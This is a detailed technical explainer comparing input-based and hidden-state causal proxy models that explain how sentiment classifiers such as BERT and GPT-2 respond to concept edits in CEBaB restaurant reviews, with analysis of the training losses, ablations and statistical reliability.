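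Both losses use only N's outputs, not its hidden states. So in principle, someone could train an input-based proxy for a model available only through a paid service, as long as the service returns probabilities. But the proxies in the original experiments all started from N's weights, which such a service would not release, so the experiments don't show how well an input-based proxy works from any other starting point.

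### What training leaves open

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IN}}$ measures how closely P's output matches the target, regardless of how P computes it. P might change its representation of the service sentiment and then compute a new rating from the sentiment on all four aspects. It might also compute the rating for the original review as before and then lower it by an amount that depends on the token. Both methods give the same loss if they produce the same probabilities.

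The network's architecture slightly limits where the token can change P's processing. In BERT, every position in the text can draw on every other position from the first layer onwards, so the token can alter how P processes the whole review. In GPT-2, each position draws only on the ones before it, so a token at the end cannot affect the processing of the review's own words, and P has to compute the change at the end of the text. Even in GPT-2, the change can involve any values in any of the twelve layers, so an experimenter who wants to know where P represents bad service has to search for it, as she would in N.

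The token gets its meaning entirely from the training pairs. "Set service to negative" comes to represent whatever distinguishes the second texts from the first in its pairs, and it has no built-in link to words such as "rude" or "slow". With sampled pairs, this includes any other differences between the two diners' reviews, so the token for good service may also represent a more enjoyable evening.

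For the same reason, the tokens can't be trusted outside the conditions in which P learned them. No training example has two tokens, so we have no reason to expect a sensible answer to "what if both the food and the service had been bad?" An experimenter also can't ask for slightly worse service, since the only values are positive, negative and unknown. A proxy trained on restaurant reviews may respond unpredictably to a hotel review, even though service and noise matter in hotels too.

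Adding a concept requires new training data as well as new tokens. Suppose a restaurant owner wants to measure the effect of price complaints on N's output. CEBaB has no price labels, so she would need to label existing reviews or pay people to edit them, run N on the new texts, and retrain P with three more tokens. She would also need a new proxy if the developers retrained N, because P imitates one particular set of weights.

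### This review or an average of similar ones?

An explanation of a single review should describe the effect of the change on that review. But P's training rewards some averaging, because P's input does not specify which counterfactual text N was given.

The definition of ICaCE allows some of this averaging. If a review never mentions the service, a worker who has to make the service negative must invent a complaint, such as a slow waiter or an insult. P's input doesn't indicate which complaint the worker will invent, so P should predict something in between. Sampled pairs also make P average over different diners' experiences, which the definition does not allow.

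The published scores offer some indirect evidence that the input-based proxy's explanations depend on the review. Wu and colleagues tested an explainer that ignores the review and always predicts the average change in N's output over the training pairs with the requested intervention. For BERT, that explainer's L2 error is about 0.8, while the proxy's is 0.63 with sampled pairs and 0.45 with human edits.

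But they would depend on the review even if P had learned only averages, because the formula subtracts N's output on that review. A better comparison is the matched text, a training review with the same four labels as the edited one. Using N's output on one such text as the prediction also gives an L2 error of about 0.8. A proxy that had learned only averages would predict something like N's mean output over all the matching texts, which is usually closer to the target than N's output on a single text. If N's outputs scatter evenly around the mean, the error shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, to just under 0.6. If N tends to put nearly all its probability on one rating, the error shrinks less, perhaps only to 0.7.

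The sampled proxy's 0.63 lies within that range, so it could come from averages over reviews with the same labels. The proxy trained on human edits scores 0.45, which is hard to reach with such averages. It probably uses details of the individual review, such as how much of the text concerns the waiter, although some of its advantage may come from habits that the editors share. A direct test would take reviews with identical labels but different wording and check whether P's predicted effects rise and fall with the effects measured on N. Wu and colleagues report only averages over all the test pairs, so their results are not enough to check this.

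## How does the hidden-state design work?

In the hidden-state design, each concept has its own fixed part of P's hidden state, called its intervention site. The experimenter changes a concept by replacing the values at its site with values from another review.

### Overwriting part of a hidden state

This operation, called an interchange intervention, takes the original text and a source input that supplies the new values. Suppose a very small network turns each review into four hidden numbers, two for service and two for food, and adds all four to 3 to get a star rating.

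| Run | Service 1 | Service 2 | Food 1 | Food 2 | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original review | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 4.8 |
| Source input | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 1.7 |
| Original with the source's service numbers | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.8 |

The original is positive about the service and the food. The source is negative about the service and mostly neutral about the food. After the swap, the rating falls from 4.8 to 2.8 because of the service alone, since both food numbers still come from the original.

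An interchange intervention gives the service numbers values that the network produces for some text, although the combination may be new. Setting them to a constant such as zero would be simpler, but the network might never produce that value there.

The swap works here because only the first two numbers encode the verdict on service. Ordinary training does not encourage this separation. If each hidden number mixes information about service, food, noise and the writer's mood, overwriting a few of them changes several things at once. The network therefore has to be trained so that the swap has the intended effect.

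### Interchange intervention training

Geiger and colleagues introduced such training in 2022. They start from a causal model, in practice a small program that a person writes, and assign each of its variables to a part of the network. In each training step they make the same swap in both. The program's variable takes the value it has on the source input, and so does the matching part of the network. The network must then give the program's output. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the program, $V$ its variable, $\mathcal{M}$ the network and $H$ the matching part of its hidden state, the loss over pairs of an original $b$ and a source $s$ is

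$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IIT}} = \sum_{b,\,s} \text{Loss}\big(\mathcal{A}_{V \leftarrow V_s}(b),\ \mathcal{M}_{H \leftarrow H_s}(b)\big)$$

where the arrow means "overwritten with", and $V_s$ and $H_s$ are the values on the source.

The network from the first section that computes logical "and" shows what one step of this training does. It has two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each 1 for true and 0 for false, and two hidden units:

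$$h_1 = 0.45a + 0.05b, \qquad h_2 = 0.05a + 0.5b$$

The network outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1, which happens only when both inputs are true. The program has one variable for each input. If the original input is (false, true) and the source input is (true, false), replacing the first variable's value with its value from the source makes both variables "true", so the program outputs "true". But after the same swap, the network has $h_1 = 0.45$ from the source and $h_2 = 0.5$ from the original, which add up to 0.95, so it outputs "false".

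One training step on this swap raises the weights 0.45 and 0.5 to about 0.50 and 0.55, and slightly changes the threshold and the weights on the two units. The swapped network then reaches 1.08, above the threshold of 0.95, and outputs "true". The network now gives the right answer on every swap and every ordinary input. The two weights of 0.05 have not changed, so each unit still contains a trace of the other input, but the trace is too weak to alter any answer.

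In a larger network, the hidden state after a swap comes partly from the run on the original input and partly from the run on the source input, so the error from the swap changes the earlier layers through both runs. Training therefore affects what those layers store at the site as well as how later layers use it.

Geiger and colleagues prove that if the loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the program correctly describes the network's computation, meaning that matching swaps always give matching outputs. They don't expect the loss to reach zero in practice, so they also report the share of swaps that give the right output.

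In their experiments, larger networks show the same gap between outputs and responses to swaps. One experiment had BERT label the logical relation between two sentences. When the training data included added examples that recombined phrases from different sentences, BERT did the task almost perfectly, but few swaps had the predicted effect. With interchange intervention training, both task performance and responses to swaps were nearly perfect, as long as the site was in the sixth layer or later. This suggests that training a network on changed inputs, as the input-based design does, isn't enough to make it represent a concept in one place.

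### Three texts in one training step

Nobody has a program that computes N's ratings, so Wu and colleagues use N itself to supply the target. The proxy must give the output that N gives on the approximate counterfactual:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HI}} = \text{CE}_S\Big(\mathcal{N}(\tilde{x}),\ \mathcal{P}_{H^{C_i} \leftarrow H_s^{C_i}}(x)\Big)$$

Here $H^{C_i}$ is the site for concept $C_i$, $H_s^{C_i}$ is its value when P runs on the source $s$, and $\text{CE}_S$ is the same smoothed cross-entropy as in the input-based design. The loss involves three texts. The examples are invented.

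| Text | Example | Network that runs on it | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, $x$ | "Superb lobster, and our waiter was lovely." | P, with the service site overwritten | Everything except the service |
| Counterfactual, $\tilde{x}$ | "Superb lobster, but our waiter was rude." | N | The target output |
| Source, $s$ | "Bland soup, slow staff, pretty terrace." | P | The values for the service site |

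P never runs on the counterfactual in this step, so it can't copy the answer from it. Its run on the original is the same up to the site, whichever change the experimenter wants. Suppose one training example makes the service in this review negative and another removes it from the review. N gives different outputs on the two edited texts, so P has to produce different outputs too. P's two runs differ only in the values at the service site, so those values must account for the whole difference in output.

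The old verdict can still affect P's output after the swap. In BERT, the words "our waiter was lovely" also influence the hidden states at other positions, which later layers can use. If those states raise the rating, P's output will be too high and the loss will increase. P therefore has to learn to ignore or outweigh the old verdict when the service site holds a different one.

A source can be any training text with the requested label for the concept. Ideally it would differ from the original on the other three concepts, so that nothing else in the source could help P reach the target, but Wu and colleagues don't require this. The source's details don't have to match the edit's either. The edit mentions a rude waiter, while the source may mention slow staff. Many sources can be paired with the same target, so P does best if its output depends on the source's sentiment about service and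 little else in the source.

Null-effect pairs, which Wu and colleagues use with sampled texts, add to this pressure. In these pairs, the source has the same service label as the original but may describe a quite different evening. P must still give N's output on the original. If the service site also encoded the source's opinion of the prices, and this affected the rating, the loss on that pair would penalise P.

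### The auxiliary loss and the final explanation

Geiger and colleagues found that interchange intervention training works better when combined with a second loss that trains the values at each site to predict the variable assigned to it. One task required a network to produce a route to an object in a grid. When the route ran in a direction missing from the training set, the network got it exactly right 0.26% of the time with interchange training alone, 14.72% with both losses, and never with the second loss alone.

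Wu and colleagues therefore add

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Multi}} = \sum_{C_i} \text{CE}\big(\text{MLP}(H_x^{C_i}),\ c_i\big)$$

where MLP is a small neural network that serves as a probe, $H_x^{C_i}$ is the site's value on review $x$, and $c_i$ is the human label for the concept. Unlike an ordinary probe's errors, this probe's errors also change P's weights, so P learns to make each verdict easy to read at its site. The full loss, with the factual term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mimic}}$ from the input-based design, is

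$$\mathcal{L} = 1 \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{Mimic}} + 1 \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{Multi}} + 3 \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{HI}}$$

Because of the auxiliary loss, P learns from human labels as well as from N. Even if N does not distinguish slow service from bad food, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{Multi}}$ still trains P to do so.

To explain N's output on a new review, the experimenter picks a source with the desired value from the training set, runs P with the swap, and subtracts N's actual output, as in the input-based design. This design needs one more run of P, on the source, but she can store the source's hidden-state values and reuse them. Since the answer depends on the source, she could average over many sources, which would take more runs.

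The design can also change two concepts at once, by overwriting the food site with values from one source and the service site with values from another. *pyvene* (2024) describes a software library for interventions on neural networks, and the library supports swaps from several sources in the same run. But each of Wu and colleagues' training pairs changes only one concept, so double swaps are untested.

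### Where to put the sites and how large to make them

BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 each represent every token by a list of 768 numbers, which every layer recomputes. Wu and colleagues divide one token's list into four sites of 192 numbers, one for each concept. They use the marker that opens every text, in the tenth layer of BERT and the eighth layer of RoBERTa. In GPT-2 they use the last token, the only one whose list can reflect the whole review, in the twelfth and final layer. The LSTM condenses a review into a single list of 300 numbers, and each concept gets 64 of them.

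Wu and colleagues chose these sites by trial. For the three larger models, they tried every second layer from the second to the twelfth. Deeper sites generally gave lower errors, but in BERT and RoBERTa the last layer was slightly worse than the best earlier layer. They think this suggests that P benefits from having some layers after the site to process the new values. Early sites may give higher errors because many later layers can still use the original words about the service.

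Wu and colleagues also tried slices of 1, 16, 64, 128 and 192 numbers. Larger slices gave lower errors in all three models, with smaller gains at each step. In the LSTM, however, 64 numbers per concept worked better than 75, the largest size that fits. A larger slice has more room for the concept, but it also replaces more of the original review's hidden state, including any leftover information about the old verdict. Their results don't separate these two effects.

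The best site depends on the network and the task. In an image network, Geiger and colleagues found that sites close to the output were ineffective, the opposite of the pattern in GPT-2. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which uses interchange intervention training for patients with type 1 diabetes, also notes that assigning variables to different parts of a network can give different results. Building a hidden-state proxy for a new model will therefore probably require a new search for the best site.

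Wu and colleagues compared the sites by their errors on the test set, then used the best ones for the rest of their results on the same test set. This slightly favours the hidden-state proxy over the input-based one in the published scores, because some of the winning site's lead may be luck that wouldn't carry over to new reviews.

### What happens without each loss

Wu and colleagues removed the losses one at a time to find out which parts of the training matter. The table shows L2 errors after training on human edits. The last column is for a proxy with random weights.

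| Explained model | All three losses | Without $\mathcal{L}_{\text{Multi}}$ | Without $\mathcal{L}_{\text{HI}}$ | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| RoBERTa | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| GPT-2 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| LSTM | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.82 |

Without $\mathcal{L}_{\text{HI}}$, the BERT proxy is hardly better than a network with random weights. The auxiliary loss still trains it to store each verdict at its site, but nothing trains the later layers to use the verdict stored there. This illustrates the weakness of probes described in the first section.

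The auxiliary loss matters much less. Removing it raises the L2 error by 0.02 for every model, which is no more than the typical variation between training runs for BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. The other two distances also get worse for all four models, so the benefit is probably real but small.

Without $\mathcal{L}_{\text{HI}}$, the RoBERTa and BERT proxies also become worse classifiers, which complicates the comparison. RoBERTa's Macro-F1 falls from 0.71 to 0.39, and BERT's from 0.69 to 0.60. This is odd, because one of the two remaining losses trains P to copy N's ratings. The cause may be the stopping rule, which uses cosine distance. As the second section explained, even a network with random weights gets a fairly good cosine distance. If P can't learn to respond to swaps, the rule may favour a version of P that has become a poor classifier. The LSTM results suggest that poor classification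 doesn't fully explain the higher L2 error, since the LSTM's Macro-F1 stays at 0.59 without $\mathcal{L}_{\text{HI}}$ while its L2 error rises from 0.54 to 0.73.

### What happens with other source inputs

After training, Wu and colleagues also tried picking sources at random, or picking those for which P's own probe predicted the right label, instead of those with the right human label. They again reported L2 errors.

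| Explained model | Human edits: right label | Random | Probe's label | Sampled pairs: right label | Random | Probe's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| RoBERTa | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| GPT-2 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| LSTM | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

Random sources raise every error sharply, so P's prediction depends on what the source puts into the site. If P had only learned to lower its rating whenever someone overwrote the service site, any source would have worked equally well. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-based Model Explanations* describes the result as a catastrophic failure, which slightly overstates it. With human edits, the BERT proxy's error with random sources is 0.70, still below the 0.74 of the best earlier method, perhaps because some random sources happen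 to have the requested value.

The probe's labels work about as well as human ones, so the experimenter can take her sources from unlabelled reviews once P is trained. With human edits, the probe's labels give slightly lower errors for three of the four models, but these differences are about as large as the variation between runs. If they are real, one explanation is that the probe's labels are based on the site itself, so using them avoids sources whose site doesn't match their human label.

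### What the loss does not guarantee

Wu and colleagues write that training forces P to store all causally relevant information about a concept at its site. The loss supports only the narrower claim that overwriting the site is enough to bring P's output close to N's output on the edited review. Two kinds of exception remain possible.

One possibility is that the concept is also stored elsewhere in the network. Suppose the toy network had a fifth hidden number that repeated the verdict on service, but the formula for the rating ignored it. Every swap would work as before, and no loss would penalise the copy. The losses are more likely to penalise a copy that affects the output. If P gave exactly the right output for every combination of an old and a new verdict, the old verdict could have no overall effect after the swap. But the BERT proxy has an average L2 error of 0.45. Some of that comes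 from noise in the edits, and some may come from words about the original waiter that still influence the rating.

The other is that the site holds more than its concept. This is hard to avoid in the three larger models, because four slices of 192 numbers fill all 768 numbers in the hidden state. It is clearest in GPT-2, where the sites are in the last layer, at the token from which the classifier computes its output. Everything that affects P's rating must therefore pass through one of the four slices. A complaint about prices may well affect N's rating. To copy that effect, P must encode the complaint in the slice for food, service, ambiance or noise. If the complaint is in the service slice, a swap removes it along with the opinion of the service, and may bring in the opinion of prices from the source input. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{HI}}$ penalises this, but P has no spare slice for the prices,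 and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mimic}}$ penalises it for leaving them out.

In BERT and RoBERTa, such information can bypass the slices because later layers can still get it from other positions in the text. The old verdict on service can bypass them in the same way.

### Stricter training

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, addressed a similar gap in interchange intervention training, which overwrites only the parts of a network that correspond to variables in the program and never tests the rest. They wanted small networks whose inner workings were known in advance, so that researchers could test whether their methods for analysing networks find the right answer.

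Their example is a program that computes $3x + 2$. Suppose a network has one unit assigned to this computation and two spare units that add $x$ and subtract $x$. For an input of 4, the output is $14 + 4 - 4 = 14$. If the assigned unit is given the value it would have for a source input of 1, the output is $5 + 4 - 4 = 5$, which is also correct. The network passes every test used in training. But if the first spare unit is given its value from the source input instead, the output becomes $14 + 1 - 4 = 11$, although this unit was supposed to play no part.

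Strict interchange intervention training adds a loss for such cases. It overwrites an unassigned part $R$ of the network with its value on a source and penalises any departure from the correct output $y_b$ for the original:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{b,\,s} \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\ \mathcal{M}_{R \leftarrow R_s}(b)\big)$$

Gupta and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on 16 small tasks. All the networks responded correctly to swaps in their assigned parts. Swaps in unassigned parts often changed the output after ordinary interchange training but had little effect after strict training.

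Even after strict training, unassigned parts of the network can still affect the output. An unassigned part can add a constant, because a swap doesn't change a constant. It may also behave differently on inputs unlike those in training. When Gupta and colleagues replaced parts with their average value, only the assigned parts affected the output, but when they set parts to zero, some unassigned ones did too. They note that the zeroing result may mean the networks don't entirely follow their programs, but also that many researchers consider zeroing an unreliable test.

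Wu and colleagues trained their proxies before this method existed, and adapting it to them would take some thought. In the BERT proxy, the unassigned parts at the tenth layer are the hidden states at all the other positions. Training with a strict loss would overwrite them with values from another review and require the same output. This would stop later layers from using the words about the old waiter, but it would also force all the other information in the review into the four slices, as in GPT-2. A fifth slice for whatever the four concepts leave out might solve this. Gupta and colleagues worked with larger units, whole attention heads and MLP blocks (the two main components of each layer), and left training on smaller parts of the hidden state to future work.

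Later projects have used strict training mainly to build test cases, and it can be slow and unreliable. Most of Gupta and colleagues' networks took one to eight hours to train on one graphics processor. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that analyse networks' internals, needed 70 hours on a more powerful processor for a single network with six layers and 64 hidden numbers per token. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports an attempt to add 30 small programs to the *InterpBench* collection. Only eight were usable, because 21 of the trained networks failed to reproduce their programs' behaviour on new inputs and one program took too long to compile. Strict training would probably be harder still with BERT, which has 12 layers, and real restaurant reviews.

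Swaps are also a weak test unless someone checks how the network responds to them without the training being tested. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes further training that concentrates the computation GPT-2 uses to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something in fewer connections. Swapping the outputs of the components that copy the name into the answer had the predicted effect 99.5% of the time, but the figure was the same for the unmodified GPT-2. A swap at an earlier step separated the models better. The GPT-2 proxy's sites are also right before the output, but training with $\mathcal{L}_{\text{HI}}$ clearly matters there, since the L2 error rises from 0.41 to 0.66 without it.

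## Which design predicts the original model's behaviour better?

The two designs predict N's responses about equally well on CEBaB, and both do better than the methods in Abraham and colleagues' original comparison. The kind of training pair affects the error far more than the choice of design.

*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-based Model Explanations* compares the two designs on four models being explained, using three distance measures and both kinds of training pair. The table shows the preprint's scores, where lower is better, averaged over three random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. Standard deviations across the seeds are in parentheses.

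| Explained model | Distance | Best earlier | Sampled pairs: input-based | Sampled pairs: hidden-state | Human edits: input-based | Human edits: hidden-state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | L2 | 0.74 (.02) | 0.63 (.01) | 0.60 (.01) | 0.45 (.02) | 0.45 (.03) |
| | Cosine | 0.59 (.03) | 0.46 (.00) | 0.45 (.00) | 0.35 (.00) | 0.36 (.04) |
| | NormDiff | 0.44 (.01) | 0.39 (.01) | 0.38 (.00) | 0.24 (.01) | 0.27 (.01) |
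| RoBERTa | L2 | 0.78 (.01) | 0.66 (.01) | 0.67 (.02) | 0.46 (.01) | 0.47 (.03) |
| | Cosine | 0.58 (.01) | 0.46 (.00) | 0.47 (.00) | 0.38 (.01) | 0.39 (.03) |
| | NormDiff | 0.45 (.00) | 0.42 (.01) | 0.45 (.03) | 0.26 (.01) | 0.29 (.05) |
| GPT-2 | L2 | 0.60 (.02) | 0.55 (.01) | 0.51 (.01) | 0.41 (.01) | 0.41 (.04) |
| | Cosine | 0.59 (.01) | 0.47 (.01) | 0.46 (.00) | 0.37 (.01) | 0.39 (.05) |
| | NormDiff | 0.40 (.01) | 0.32 (.01) | 0.30 (.00) | 0.23 (.01) | 0.27 (.05) |
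| LSTM | L2 | 0.73 (.01) | 0.66 (.01) | 0.64 (.02) | 0.52 (.00) | 0.54 (.01) |
| | Cosine | 0.64 (.01) | 0.50 (.00) | 0.50 (.01) | 0.45 (.01) | 0.46 (.00) |
| | NormDiff | 0.50 (.01) | 0.42 (.00) | 0.41 (.01) | 0.34 (.01) | 0.36 (.00) |

Of the 48 proxy scores, 47 are lower than the best earlier score, and one, the hidden-state proxy's NormDiff for RoBERTa with sampled pairs, equals it. Wu and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the result when they write that both designs beat the best earlier score by a large margin in every setting.

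With sampled pairs, the hidden-state proxy has the lower error in eight of the twelve rows and the input-based proxy in three, all for RoBERTa. With human edits, the input-based proxy has the lower error in ten rows and ties in the other two.

### How high the bar was

For each model and distance in the "best earlier" column, Wu and colleagues took the lowest error that any method in the original comparison reached, so the column combines several methods. For BERT, the L2 score comes from the S-Learner and the NormDiff score from the matched text described in the second section. The cosine score comes from INLP, a method that erases a concept from N's hidden states and measures how the output changes. INLP's L2 error is 0.80, so a reader who chose a single earlier method would have gotten worse results than the column suggests.

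The S-Learner is the best earlier method for all four models on L2, the most informative of the three distances. The proxies' L2 errors are 0.19 to 0.32 lower than the S-Learner's with human edits and 0.05 to 0.14 lower with sampled pairs. These gaps are too large to be chance variation in training.

If P puts too much probability on one star rating and too little on another, the L2 error is $\sqrt{2}$ times the misplaced probability. An error of 0.74 then means 52 percentage points on the wrong rating, and 0.45 means 32 points. The second is much better, but still a big mistake to make on a typical review. L2 also ignores the order of the ratings, so predicting three stars instead of two counts as much as predicting five instead of two.

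On this measure, the earlier methods did little or no better than a baseline with no proxy training. For this baseline, Wu and colleagues used N itself as a hidden-state proxy and swapped the usual slices of its hidden state, although N had not been trained to store particular concepts in them. The L2 error was 0.80 for BERT, 0.84 for RoBERTa, 0.65 for GPT-2 and 0.73 for the LSTM. The best earlier methods had errors about 0.06 lower for the three larger models and no lower for the LSTM.

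Errors are hard to compare across explained models. GPT-2's proxies have the lowest L2 errors in the table, but nearly every other method also gets its lowest L2 error on GPT-2, even the random text. GPT-2's outputs probably vary less from one review to another, which would make any prediction look more accurate.

### Do the proxies win only because they see more data?

The earlier methods learned from ordinary reviews, while the proxies also learned from thousands of counterfactual pairs. Perhaps any method would have improved with the same data. Wu and colleagues tested this with the S-Learner.

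Their version works in two steps. A separate BERT classifier $\mathcal{B}$ reads the review and predicts its four concept labels. A logistic regression LR then predicts N's output from those labels. To estimate the effect of a change, the experimenter replaces one predicted label and compares the two results:

$$\mathcal{E}^{S}(x;\, C_i \leftarrow c') = \text{LR}\big(\mathcal{B}(x)_{C_i \leftarrow c'}\big) - \text{LR}\big(\mathcal{B}(x)\big)$$

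For "Superb lobster, and our waiter was lovely", $\mathcal{B}$ should predict positive for food and service and unknown for the other two aspects. The experimenter then changes the service label to negative, and the regression gives N's likely output for a review with good food and bad service.

Wu and colleagues then added the counterfactual texts to the S-Learner's training data. The S-Learner's L2 error for BERT stayed at 0.74 with sampled texts and fell to 0.73 with human edits. For the other three models, the error changed by at most 0.01. They conclude that the proxies' advantage most likely comes from training on counterfactual targets rather than mainly from the extra data.

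The S-Learner is a poor test of this because it could hardly have benefited from more data. Four concepts with three values each allow only 81 combinations of labels, and every review with the same predicted labels gets the same explanation. The labels are coarse, so a waiter who forgot the bread and one who insulted the guests both count as negative service. The original 1,755 reviews were probably enough to estimate the regression's few weights, so ten thousand more could have changed them little. The S-Learner also treats each added text as a separate review and doesn't use the link between an edit and its original.

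A stronger test would train a network as large as P on the same texts without the pairing. The network could receive each review with its four labels and learn to reproduce N's output on that review. The experimenter would then change a label and measure how the output changed. The network might well ignore the labels, since the text already contains the same information, and so predict that changing a label has no effect. If so, the pairs would provide something that extra texts cannot.

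Other baselines provide some support for Wu and colleagues' conclusion. The explainer that always predicts N's average change over the training pairs also learns from counterfactual targets, yet its L2 error for BERT with human edits is 0.80. So pairs alone are not enough, and the method also has to adapt its prediction to the review, as P does.

A variant of that explainer averages the change in the human star ratings and never runs N. Its L2 error is 0.81 for BERT, and for every model it is within 0.02 of the error of the version that uses N's outputs. For average effects, this benchmark therefore barely distinguishes a method that uses N's outputs from one that uses only human ratings. The same could be partly true of individual predictions, because N's ratings often agree with human ones. Scoring BERT's proxy against RoBERTa's outputs would test this. If the error hardly rose, much of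 what the proxy had learned would be about restaurant reviews in general.

### The training pairs matter more than the design

Replacing sampled pairs with human edits lowers the L2 error by 0.10 to 0.20, depending on the model and design. The two designs differ by at most 0.04 when they use the same kind of pair. Someone with a fixed budget would therefore reduce the error more by using human edits than by choosing the better design.

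Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the quality of the counterfactuals. This probably explains much of it, since a sampled text differs from the original in many ways besides the intended change. But the two training sets also differ in other ways.

The sampled set is less varied than the human-edited set. It has almost four times as many pairs but less than a sixth as many texts.

Another is that N was trained on the 1,755 texts that make up the sampled pairs, each with its correct rating. Its outputs on these texts are therefore probably more confident, and closer to the human ratings, than its outputs on new reviews. A proxy that trains on sampled pairs learns only from these outputs, but the test measures how N responds to new reviews. About 85% of the texts in the human-edited set are new to N, so its outputs there should be more like its outputs in the test.

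One could separate these explanations by matching labels across all 11,728 texts of the inclusive training set instead of only the 1,755. The pairs would still come from different diners, but the variety of texts and N's familiarity with them would be the same as in the human-edited set. If the error fell most of the way to 0.45, label-matched pairs would be a better option than they now appear.

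The sampled proxies do relatively poorly on NormDiff, the distance that compares only the sizes of effects. For RoBERTa, they score 0.42 and 0.45, while using N's output on one matched text gives 0.45. This may be because a proxy that can't tell which partner a review will get does best by averaging over the possibilities. That spreads its probability over several ratings, whereas N often puts most of its probability on one. The matched text may be the wrong review, but N's output on it is as concentrated as a real output, so the predicted effect tends to have a realistic size.

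### Token or swap?

The gaps between the designs are small enough for random variation in training to matter. With three runs per design, a gap must be about 2.3 times the standard deviation of the runs to be significant at the 5% level in an ordinary test. That is a gap of 0.023 if the standard deviation is 0.01, or about 0.07 if it is 0.03.

By this standard, the hidden-state proxy's lead on L2 with sampled pairs is large enough to count for BERT (0.03) and GPT-2 (0.04), but not for the LSTM, where it varies more between runs. RoBERTa's gap of 0.01 in favour of the input-based proxy is too small to count. With human edits, only the LSTM's gap of 0.02 is large enough, also in favour of the input-based proxy, and rounding makes even that uncertain.

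Standard deviations from three runs are unreliable. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the printed one. The preprint also gives two different standard deviations for the hidden-state proxy's average NormDiff of 0.27 for BERT, 0.01 in the main results and 0.04 in an appendix. The input-based proxy's lead of 0.03 would be significant with the first but well within the noise with the second.

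The input-based proxy wins ten of the twelve comparisons with human edits, but this is weaker evidence than ten wins in twelve independent comparisons would be. The three distances are measured on the same trained proxies, so they tend to agree, which leaves effectively four comparisons, one per model. If the designs were equally good, one of them would still lead in all four about one time in eight.

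The designs differ more clearly in how much their results vary between runs. With human edits, the standard deviation of the L2 error for the three larger models is 0.03 or 0.04 with the hidden-state proxy and 0.01 or 0.02 with the input-based proxy. The gap is wider on cosine distance, at 0.03 to 0.05 for the hidden-state proxy and at most 0.01 for the input-based one. Training only one proxy is therefore riskier with the hidden-state design, even though the averages are almost the same.

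The ranking also depends on how the experimenter picks the source inputs. The main results use sources with the right human label. If the experimenter instead picks sources by the probe's labels, the hidden-state proxy's L2 error on human edits is 0.02 lower than the input-based proxy's for BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, so the L2 ranking reverses for these three models. The standard deviations also fall to 0.01 or 0.02, which suggests that poorly matched sources caused some of the variation. For the LSTM, the input-based proxy stays ahead, at 0.52 against 0.55.

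It is unclear why the hidden-state design does better with sampled pairs on some models. One possible reason is its auxiliary loss, which gives it the human concept labels of each review, while the input-based proxy never receives them. These labels could be especially useful when the counterfactual targets are noisy, because they help P identify which words concern the service. Wu and colleagues tested removing that loss only with human edits, so its effect with sampled pairs is unknown. The designs also differ in learning rate, batch size and how soon training stops, so the lead may have little to do with whether a proxy uses tokens or swaps.

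### Choosing the intervention sites on the test set

Wu and colleagues used test-set errors to choose the hidden-state proxy's intervention sites. The input-based proxy has no sites to choose, so it could not benefit in the same way.

Picking the best of several noisy scores makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose six layers were equally good and each score was an average over three runs. If the standard deviation between runs were 0.01, each average would typically be off by about 0.006, and the best of the six would look about 0.007 better than it should. If the standard deviation were 0.03, it would look about 0.02 better.

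These figures are upper estimates for the choice of layer, because early layers did clearly worse, which leaves fewer layers that could plausibly have been chosen. The estimates also assume that the main results come from the same runs as the search. If Wu and colleagues trained new proxies for the main results, any lucky results from the earlier runs would not carry over, though a site that happened to suit these test reviews would keep its advantage.

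With sampled pairs, the hidden-state proxy's leads of 0.03 and 0.04 are probably too large for the choice of site to explain. With human edits, correcting for that choice could turn a tie on L2 into a small lead for the input-based proxy. Both designs would still beat the earlier methods, since the input-based proxy does so without any choice of site.

Wu and colleagues could have chosen the sites on CEBaB's development set and left the test set untouched. The development set has 3,898 pairs, almost as many as the 3,958 in the test set, and they already used it to decide when to stop training. Preferring the probe's labels for the source inputs because they gave lower test errors also means using the test set to make a design choice.

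### One dataset and one team

All these scores come from one task, predicting the star ratings of short restaurant reviews, and from four concepts that reviewers mention often and judge as good or bad. A concept in a medical note or a job application may be harder to change without changing other things. The test edits also come from the same crowdsourcing project as the human-edited training pairs, so the lowest errors in the table may partly reflect the workers' shared editing habits. This is less of a concern for the scores with sampled pairs, because those proxies never trained on pairs of an original and its edit.

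The test set also has fewer independent examples than pairs. CEBaB has between six and seven texts for every original review, so the 1,689 test texts probably come from about 250 originals. Pairs from the same original share most of their wording, and a proxy that gets one wrong will often get the others wrong. The reported standard deviations measure only variation between training runs, and a different sample of 250 reviews could shift the scores further. Both designs are tested on the same reviews, though, so some of this sampling variation would cancel when they are compared.

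The scores are averages over all four concepts and every kind of change. One design could be better at predicting the effect of removing a complaint and the other at predicting the effect of turning praise into criticism, and the averages wouldn't show it. A restaurant owner who cares only about service also can't tell from these results which proxy to use.

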